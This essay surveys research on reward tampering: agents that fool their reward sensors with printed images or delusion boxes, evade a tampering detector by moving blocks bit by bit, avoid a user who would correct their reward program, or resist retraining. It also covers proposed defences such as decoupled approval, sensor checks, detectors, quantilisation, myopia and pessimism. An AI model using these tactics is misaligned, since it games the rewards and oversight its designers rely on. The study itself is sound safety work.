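This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the question was. A printed number instead replaces the score. If the paper turns every score into 10, working averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 and raising the paper averages 5. Working is still ahead, but by only half as much. If the paper is always up, both actions average 10 and the robot learns nothing. Decoupling can remove the reward for this kind of spoof but cannot recover the information that the spoof hides.

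Uesato and colleagues identify a worse case, the self-aggrandizing action, which increases the score only for questions about itself. For example, the overseer might be a vision-language model, and the robot might have a sheet of paper that reads "raising this paper deserves a 10". If the robot raises the sheet in a fraction p of steps, the average score for raising it is 10p, while working still scores 1, so raising it scores higher once p exceeds 0.1. The researchers suspect that their method could still be safe if such actions are rare enough at each step, which is true in this example when p is below 0.1.

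In the experiment, they counted an episode as tampering if the agent's reading was ever more than 10 away from the correct value.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
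| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Decoupling brought the policy-gradient agent down to that level. But switching to approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over ordinary rewards. The agents with plain approval gathered apples until their route passed near a block, then picked up the block. Decoupling is meant to prevent this one-step trick.

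The results are encouraging because the blocks probably don't satisfy the proof's assumption exactly. But the overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its scores were far better informed than a person's might be. A human overseer would also have to judge actions the robot never took, without seeing what they would have led to. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, which required far more feedback than any person could provide.

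### Several sensors and one screen

A simpler way to get other evidence is to install more sensors. If each of three cameras gives a false high reading 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million readings. But if an agent finds an action that fools all three, it can repeat that action. The errors are then no longer independent, and the two extra cameras no longer help.

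How the designers combine the readings also matters. Suppose three sensors correctly read 0.4 and the agent makes one of them read 1. If the reward is the average, it rises to 0.6, so the agent earns something for each sensor it fools and can learn to fool them one at a time. If the reward is the lowest of the three readings, it stays at 0.4 until the agent has fooled them all. But a single broken sensor can then eliminate the reward for good work.

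Using different kinds of sensors helps because a single trick is less likely to fool all of them. A photograph of a finished chair may fool every camera in the room, but it weighs less than a chair. For a robot arm with a few objects within reach, a camera and a scale together may be a strong defence.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about a much more capable AI system, which controls a vault full of machinery that protects a diamond. A neural network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out a plan that leads to one. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. A related post, *some hacky elk ideas*, concentrates on whether there is a screen in front of the camera.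 Such a screen would fool the camera in the same way as the sheet of paper, but with a moving picture.

The owners could install many cameras that watch one another. Christiano and his co-authors think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. The vault system searches for plans that look good on every sensor, so a new sensor makes such a plan harder to find but no less attractive. The owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A later post from the Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, discusses having an AI design new sensors or experiments to expose the tampering, but gives counterexamples to that too.

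The report therefore looks for evidence inside the predictor. If a thief takes the diamond and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show one, the predictor must have somehow accounted for the screen. The owners could add a second output to the network, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

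This is another form of the problem of the box and the camera. One reporter, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information into words. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the right answer in every simple case, so training for accuracy on those cases could produce either one. They differ only when the screen is good enough to fool a person, which is when the owners most need a correct answer.

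### Real and faked successes

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of text examples to study whether a detector can learn to recognise tampering that people have missed. Each example describes some events and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether things turned out well. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, which are simple, but may be wrong in the untrusted ones.

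The difficult cases are those where every measurement is positive. Roger and colleagues call such an example a *real positive* if the outcome was truly good and a *fake positive* if it wasn't. A detector has to score real positives above fake ones without being given the true outcome of any untrusted example during training. The researchers measured how well detectors did this using AUROC, with real positives as the positive class and fake positives as the negative class.

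One dataset turns the diamond story into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already made the vault report full shine and print the right word, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. A tenth of the 20,000 untrusted training programs are fake positives like this.

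Another set contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors. The auditors check the bank's website, call the bank and examine the transactions. The two remaining sets involve edited texts and computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

The most successful method overall relied on failed attempts to fool the measurements. When two measurements disagree, something has probably gone wrong, and the owners can see the disagreement without knowing what really happened. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the network's internal activity in those cases from its activity in trusted cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. A robot at a workbench might provide similar examples by blocking one camera with a card while a second camera could still see the display. The method depends on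 such failures happening and being similar to the attempts that succeed.

The researchers compared each method with a detector trained on the true outcomes, which they used as an upper bound. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the upper bound. The method based on disagreements did best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect, and it helped somewhat with the edited texts. On the computer programs, no method did much better than the baselines.

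Some detectors that learned only from trusted stories did worse than chance, tending to rate the fakes above the real successes. This suggests that lessons from easy cases may not carry over to harder ones.

The examples were also fixed in advance, and no agent was looking for fakes that the detector would miss. Even a high score would therefore be weak evidence of how long the detector would keep working as part of a reward.

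### "That was a fake"

The detectors in these tests had no labelled examples of fake readings to learn from, but designers can make some by holding a printed image in front of the camera and telling the agent that the reading doesn't count.

*Environmental goals*, a page on the reference website Arbital, proposes a way to study this. The page includes remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In its main example, the designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera films the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. The agent could earn the reward with a fake apricot, or by taking control of the button or its signal.

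The page turns this into a toy problem, which nobody had tested when the page was written. The environment has a list of hidden variables, and the first represents the apricot. Early in training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example to numbers between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, the agent can only get the reward by producing a real apricot. The designers then widen the range, which gives the agent easier ways to get the reward without producing an apricot.

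The first few times they widen the range, an extra signal, Q, shows the agent when it has obtained the reward, R, in a fake way. Later they switch Q off and widen the range again, hoping the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general, including kinds that Q never marked.

The proposal rules out some easy ways to pass. An agent that stops learning would avoid new fakes, so the agent must also use its wider range of actions to get better at producing apricots. The camera's picture must not contain any permanently reliable sign of an apricot, because a capable agent could put a television screen in front of any sensor. The agent must eventually be able to interfere with Q too.

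A host of Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether the designers could hold up the sheet of paper a few times during training and indicate that it was not the real thing. Cohen replied that they would need a signal to indicate this, such as a button. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which reward is the number the camera records "as long as the button is not pressed".

| Situation | Number on the box | Number in the image | Button | Distal hypothesis | Revised proximal hypothesis |
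|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.4 | 0.4 | Not pressed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper, marked as false | 0.4 | 1 | Pressed | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Paper, unmarked | 0.4 | 1 | Not pressed | 0.4 | 1 |

The training contains only the first two situations, and the hypotheses disagree only about the third.

Cohen still sees some promise in the idea. The exception complicates the proximal hypothesis but not the distal one. By the same rule as in the chess example, an exception that takes ten bits to describe makes the proximal hypothesis about a thousand times less likely. With enough exceptions like this, the agent might never take the hypothesis seriously. Cohen said he would like people to investigate whether this could work.

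If an agent that is still learning from the camera ever holds up the paper when nobody presses the button, the resulting reward of 1 counts against the distal hypothesis, as in the original paper test. Marked examples can make the agent less likely to try this, but they can't change the result if it does. The designers would have to mark fakes reliably for as long as the agent learns, or stop the learning before it encounters an unmarked fake.

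Uesato and colleagues ran something close to this experiment in the simulation with blocks. They trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. When tested on a separate agent that had learned to tamper, the network detected every episode that contained tampering. They then trained a new agent on ordinary rewards, with a penalty whenever the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%.

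The new agent took longer to begin tampering, but it eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, whereas the earlier agent had pushed one block into place. The new agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. It had learned from the penalty to avoid the kind of tampering in the examples, but it was still rewarded for every other kind.

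The same penalty worked better on an agent whose rewards the blocks couldn't affect, cutting tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining a detector with a training method that doesn't reward tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a finished agent, because an agent that never trained against it has had no chance to learn the detector's weaknesses.

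### When marked examples might generalise

A recent theorem shows why correct marks are not enough by themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that scores the answers, making no mistakes in training but able to make them elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among agents that do perfectly in training, it may produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of what the agent itself believes. A more general result in the paper covers any two goals that call for the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards, such as "avoid false readings" and "avoid readings that somebody will mark as false".

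The theorem shows only that this may happen. Real training methods are more likely to produce some rules than others, such as rules that a network can represent easily. Marked examples could therefore work if "the view is false" is easier for the network to learn than "somebody will press the button". Friedl and colleagues offer no method for ensuring this and call for more experiments, including benchmarks like those of Roger and colleagues.

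Mistakes in the marking make things worse. If the owners mark every paper they notice but regularly miss papers in dim light, an agent that learns to avoid all false readings earns less than one that uses the paper in dim light. Friedl and colleagues prove a corresponding result for question answering. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up copying the evaluator's judgement, including the mistakes.

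Designers can avoid some of these mistakes by staging the fakes themselves, since the person who stages one knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault camera with a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is still correct, so training now penalises a reporter that only imitates the observer. But a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses would do as well in training as an honest one, and it would miss a weakness that no person knew about. This objection is serious for a vault run by a system whose model of physics is better than its owners', but it matters less for a robot arm at a bench, because people can probably list most of the ways the arm could fool a camera.

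The variety of the fakes should matter too. The Alignment Research Center's later post describes a hope that hidden tampering will resemble visible tampering, for instance by exploiting similar facts. If every marked fake is a white card, an agent may learn only to avoid white cards. If the fakes also include phone screens, photographs and mirrors, fewer simple rules fit them all, and one of those is "the camera can't see the display".

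An experiment could test this with a robot arm, a camera and a display. The researchers would mark some kinds of fake during training and withhold others. They would then stop both the marking and the learning, put the withheld kinds within the robot's reach, and see whether it used them or continued its task.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky worries that marked examples might teach an agent only to avoid interfering in one particular way itself, without giving it a goal in the outside world. This suggests a harder test, in which somebody other than the robot puts a card in front of the camera. A robot that had learned only not to hold up cards might leave it there and accept the high reading, while one pursuing the number on the display would have a reason to move it.

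## Changing what the agent maximises

A robot that maximises the camera's reading has no reason to remove a stranger's card from in front of the lens, because the card raises the reading. Some researchers therefore propose changing what the agent maximises, or how hard it tries, instead of improving the sensor.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. The program takes what the agent would have observed as input, and the agent observes the output instead. A sheet of paper in front of a lens is a crude delusion box that covers part of one sensor's view.

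If the agent's reward is part of what it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent can program the box to replace it with a 1. Ring and Orseau worked out how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. If it tries the box, it expects at least P × 1 per step, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't, it expects at most

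P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r),

which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

| Expected reward without the box, r | The agent uses the box once P exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that is already doing well has more to lose, so it needs to be more confident before trying the box. But these thresholds are upper limits, because the assumptions in the calculation favour honest work wherever possible. If honest work earned r whether or not the box existed, the agent would try the box as soon as P exceeded r, so the threshold for r = 0.2 would be 0.2 instead of 0.56. If a failed attempt didn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero would be enough. Ring and Orseau also assume that the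 agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary.

Removing the reward signal does not solve the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal, but it uses its observations to judge whether it has reached that goal. For a robot, the goal might be a certain picture of a finished chair. The value of reaching the goal halves with each step. If the box can produce the picture in two steps and building the chair takes six, the agent uses the box once P, the probability it assigns to the box working, exceeds 2^(2−6), or 1/16. Another agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so this agent programs the box to show something predictable.

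Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. It tries to learn as much as possible, and it learns most from observations it did not expect. Since it wrote the box's program, it can learn very little from the output. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent will not use the box consistently. It would leave a reward camera's lens uncovered, but it would not aim for a high number on the display, so it would be of little use to the camera's owners.

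Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments", because the reasoning falls short of full proof. They also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the rewritten agent would do nothing but set its own reward to 0. An agent that uses the box already receives a reward of 1 at every step, so it can improve only how long its program survives. It therefore acts just like an agent built to survive. Cohen reached a similar conclusion eleven years later in the fortress argument, which adds assumptions about what the agent could achieve.

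### Scoring the world instead of the reading

People can care about things they are not observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model of the house, built partly from past observations. Watching a film would change what he sees without changing that model, because he knows that films are make-believe.

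Hibbard proposes that an agent should work in the same way. It first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates how good things are from the states in the model. If h is everything the agent has done and observed, z is one possible history of the world's hidden states, and u(h, z) is how good that history would be, the agent's utility is

U(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h) × u(h, z).

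Suppose the magic box displays 0.4, and the robot has a plan that it expects to raise the number to 0.6.

| Plan | Predicted reading | Predicted number on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Useful work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper in front of the lens | 1 | 0.4 |

An agent that scores plans by the camera's predicted reading will choose to show the camera the printed paper. An agent that scores them by the predicted number on the box will choose to do the work instead. It can still predict that the paper would produce a reading of 1, but that reading adds nothing to its score.

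The printed image could lower the second agent's score, because it hides the box. Hibbard demonstrates this in a tiny world with three hidden on-off variables, which follow a repeating pattern with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and tries to match the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because its guesses would become less accurate. After 69 steps without looking, the chance that no disruption has occurred is half.

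In a completely predictable world, this reason to leave the camera uncovered disappears, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to look. Covering the camera would neither help nor harm such an agent. Hibbard also acknowledges that the demonstration relies on examples and does not prove that all agents of this type avoid deluding themselves.

### Following the arrows

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines the same idea more generally. It defines input tampering as changing the relationship between the reward program's input and the features of the world that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended. The definition needs careful wording because a robot that turns its head also changes what its camera sees, which is normally fine. With a picture in front of the lens, the camera still works normally, but its image no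 longer depends on the number on the box.

To find out where an agent might have a reason to tamper, the paper uses *causal influence diagrams*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A reward camera has two such paths:

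- action → number on the box → image → reward
- action → what is in front of the lens → image → reward

The owners want the agent to use the first path, and the second shows that it may have a reason to tamper. It may also have none, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another, and a robot with no paper in reach could have the same diagram. A missing path is more informative, because if the diagram is correct and no path to reward passes through something, the agent has no reason to influence it, however capable the agent becomes.

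The same method applies to an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent uses its current reward program to score imagined futures. Suppose the agent considers rewriting the program so that it always outputs 1. The current program would still score that future at 0.4, so the agent gains nothing by the change. This removes a reason to tamper with the computer, but the agent still has a reason to put a picture of a 1 in front of the lens, because the current program would score that as 1.

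The proposal can also make an agent resist correction. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent visits a user, who corrects the program. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current program scores that outcome higher. An agent that plans as if its current program would never change has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds.

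For the lens, the paper develops Hibbard's suggestion into *belief-based rewards*. The reward program receives the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera's image. Suppose the agent believes that a job is finished with probability 0.4, and the camera would normally show a 1 only if it were. If the agent holds up a paper with a 1 on it, the camera shows a 1 in either case. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

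(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

The agent knows that it held up the paper, so the image gives it no evidence that the job is finished, and neither its belief nor its reward changes. More generally, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect an observation to raise its confidence, because the possible rises and falls average out to zero. If its reward is its confidence that the job is finished, it can raise its expected reward only by making the job more likely to be finished.

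The scheme depends on the reward program interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that a job is finished as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that still read only the first number would reward unfinished jobs. Designers have to keep the reward program matched to the model's encoding, and an agent that foresees a mismatch may have a reason to resist retraining. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, or its beliefs will contain no information about that.

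### A model learned through the same camera

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumes that the agent already knows how paper can affect a camera's reading. A robot that learns its model from the camera has to discover this. Suppose it holds up a card and the reading jumps to 1. The card may have blocked the camera's view, or raising it may have changed the number on the box. If the robot adopts the second explanation, it will hold up the card in order to change the number on the box.

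Further evidence can correct this mistake. The box still reads 0.4 when the card comes down, a second camera may have the box in view the whole time, and cards do not usually control displays. A more capable agent should be better at working this out. This is an advantage of model-based utility over ordinary reward, under which a more capable agent is better at finding spoofs.

Connecting the goal to the right part of the model is harder. In Hibbard's proposal, the designers write a description in advance, such as "John Smith is healthy", and a matching program looks for the part of the learned model that fits it. Hibbard assumes this program exists and does not design it. For the reward camera, the goal could be attached to the part of the learned model that represents the number on the box (the distal hypothesis) or the part that represents the number in the image (the proximal hypothesis).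 Examples from ordinary experience cannot show the matching program which one the designers mean.

The outcome still differs from that of the original thought experiment, where the paper test counted as evidence about what the agent was maximising and always favoured the proximal hypothesis. If designers manage to attach the goal to the box and leave it there, the agent can learn about its camera from reading a 1 on a sheet of paper, but it learns nothing about its goal. But if they attach the goal to the image by accident, the agent's experience won't correct the mistake. Hibbard accepts that a description may match several parts of a model or none, and that the approach cannot work when designers know nothing about the environment in advance.

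An agent with the right goal can still lack the information it needs to achieve it. In the formal model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that pursued true reward could still lose nearly all of it, because nothing it observed elsewhere could expose a false reading. Model-based utility therefore works best alongside decoupled feedback or a second sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* leaves it to later work to turn its principles into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

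### Picking at random among good options

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, keeps the observed reward but makes the agent pursue it less aggressively. The agent picks at random from all the options with a reading above some threshold, instead of taking the one with the highest reading.

Suppose a robot has found ten ways of finishing a job, each with a correct reading of at least 0.8, and a printed image that produces a reading of 1. A maximiser chooses the image and gets a true reward of 0. A quantilising robot with a threshold of 0.8 can't identify the spoof either, but it picks one of the eleven options at random, so its expected true reward is at least 10/11 × 0.8, or about 0.73.

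Raising the threshold improves the honest options that remain but leaves fewer of them, so the spoof becomes a more likely choice. Everitt and colleagues calculated the best compromise under the conditions of their earlier theorem, in which good states are common and the agent can stay wherever it likes. Let x be the share of states that are corrupt and δ the threshold. At least a share 1 − δ of the states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most x/(1 − δ). The expected true reward per step is then at least

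δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √x, which gives (1 − √x)². If two states in a thousand are corrupt, the threshold δ is about 0.96 and the agent loses at most about 0.09 per step, whereas the two agents in the earlier theorem could lose 0.999.

The researchers also tested quantilisation on the grid of 25 tiles where Q-learning had settled on the false tile. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The last column is my calculation of what an agent would earn by choosing evenly between the false tile and the goal tiles, which together are the only tiles above any of the three thresholds.

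| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what an even choice would give and far better than Q-learning's. With one goal tile and the higher thresholds, the agent did much worse than it should by definition, so the program apparently did not choose evenly in those cases. Results also varied greatly between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks with it, and an owner whose robot picked the false tile would get nothing.

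Other kinds of randomness helped less. A version of Q-learning that usually, but not always, takes the best-looking action earned between 0.03 and 0.11. If most actions lead to the spoof, choosing actions at random leads there too. Quantilisation has a similar weakness if designers count the options badly. For example, a robot might find a thousand slightly different ways to hold up a card and only ten ways to finish the job. Everitt and colleagues deal with this by requiring the options to get their reward from separate states, but their general method must evaluate every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

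The method is more promising where cheating scores only slightly higher than doing the task. In the boat race, going in circles scored about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues think an agent could give up that 20% and choose from a large range of winning policies. The problem is much harder when the agent can show the camera a printed 1 and the job itself usually reads 0.4, because any threshold that excludes ordinary work leaves mostly spoofs.

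### Short horizons

Quantilisation is one of five remedies that Cohen and colleagues assess in their paper on tampering. Cohen discussed all five on the podcast Hear This Idea, including myopic agents, which have short horizons.

Cohen worries that an agent that counts only the next hour's reward could tamper with the clock. If a timer signals the end of the hour, the agent might block the signal and keep collecting reward. Designers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

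Cohen suggests combining a short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator goes in with the agent, which can only display text, and gives it rewards. The agent tries to maximise only the rewards it receives before the door opens. If a detector finds that information may be leaking out, the session ends early. The agent can learn from all its past sessions without trying to increase its reward in later ones. It might still flatter or manipulate the operator, but Cohen thinks it would have no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving. The drawback is that the agent can be useful outside the room only through what the operator understands.

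In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, a method that trains agents to optimise over a short horizon. It kept agents from blocking a camera, but it would do little to stop a robot from showing the camera a printed image it is already holding. A short horizon protects better against long-term plans to defend a spoof than against the spoof itself.

### Expecting the worst

Cohen and Hutter designed a risk-averse agent that keeps a set of hypotheses that fit its past experience reasonably well. For each plan, it finds the lowest reward that any of these hypotheses predicts, then chooses the plan for which that reward is highest. The table applies this method to the printed image, with an added hypothesis in which the owners react by switching the robot off.

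| Plan | Reward follows the box | Reward follows the image | Owners switch the robot off | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hold up the paper | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary agent that gave the three hypotheses equal weight would expect about 0.47 from the paper and would try it, while the pessimistic agent keeps working. When every option looks bad, the pessimistic agent asks a human mentor to act for it, and gradually learns that the mentor's actions are safe. Cohen expects it to eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

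How much better the agent could do depends on how pessimistic it is. An agent that considers too few hypotheses may leave out the one that makes the paper look dangerous, while one that considers too many may never try anything its mentor has not done. Pessimism also protects mainly against things the agent has not tried. If someone has accidentally left a card in front of the lens for a week without consequences, every hypothesis that fits the record must allow for a week of high rewards.

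The original design is a mathematical ideal, and Cohen said he was finding it difficult to develop a practical version. He was more hopeful about a system called RAMBO. It trains one neural network to choose actions that earn high reward and another to predict low reward for those actions. The second network must also remain fairly accurate about past data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, who developed RAMBO, tested it on fixed collections of past experience, where the agent cannot experiment as it learns. Cohen thinks a larger version could plausibly be safe and better than people at its tasks.

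### Copying people

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It needs no reward camera, so a printed 1 can't fool it. Cohen would most like developers to adopt this remedy. He argues that no person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. He worries that developers will want systems that do better than the people they copy.

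*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, raises a different worry about imitators that guess wrongly. In its example, an agent sees someone buying paperclips, concludes that people tend to acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into paperclips. Cohen said he had found no argument of this kind convincing. The example seems to describe an agent that infers a goal and pursues it to an extreme, rather than one that copies what a person does next.

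The post also notes that an imitator with a short horizon would never give a person a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later. An imitator that optimised for its future accuracy might, for the same reason that Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box. Imitation is therefore safer when the agent gets no credit for making its future predictions easier.

Quantilisation lets an agent do better than the people it copies. In the version Cohen describes, the agent imitates only the better part of what a person might do, for example the best 10% as judged by reward. If the person would do something with probability p, an agent restricted to the best fraction f does it with probability at most p/f. With f at 10%, the agent has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something the person had a one-in-a-million chance of doing.

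The limit gives little protection if the imitator is uncertain about what people do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor may assign a one-in-a-million chance to each of many strange actions because it cannot rule them out. If the agent then restricts itself to the best trillionth of the imitator's predictions, p/f is a million. Since no probability can exceed one, this limit has no effect, and the agent can choose whichever strange action earns the most reward. Cohen suggests an imitator that acts only when it is confident a person would do the same, and otherwise asks for a demonstration.

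### Working out what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches people, infers what goal would explain their behaviour, and pursues that goal itself. It has no reward signal to tamper with, but it still observes the behaviour through a sensor. Cohen's main concern is that this brings back the proximal hypothesis. A person may act to do some good in the world, but their actions also reliably put records of human-like actions into the agent's computer. An agent that mistook this effect for the person's goal would try to keep such records arriving, and might take control of the computer to do it. Cohen thinks agents may find this hypothesis less plausible than its counterpart for rewards, so the danger could be smaller.

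Everitt and colleagues give an example where the agent draws the wrong conclusion without any plan to tamper. In the second of two situations, the agent always sees the person trying to stay, but half the time the person ends up in the first situation anyway. The person may want to stay and often fail, or the sensor may be misreading a person who wants to leave and often fails. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers sensor faults unlikely concludes that the person prefers the second situation and remains there permanently, which is the worst thing it could do if the sensor was at fault. The researchers note that this mistake requires a more contrived setup than a false reward does, so these agents may be less vulnerable.

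The agent also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Hong and colleagues, who found that in tasks with continuously varying actions, such as moving a robot arm, even an arbitrarily small error in this model can make the inferred reward almost arbitrarily wrong. Designers have to supply the model because the agent never observes people's true wishes and so can't check a model against them. A common choice is to assume that people usually pick actions that serve their goals. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, that assumption need not hold for data the agent has tampered with, so the model gives no reliable way to interpret a recording the agent has altered or staged.
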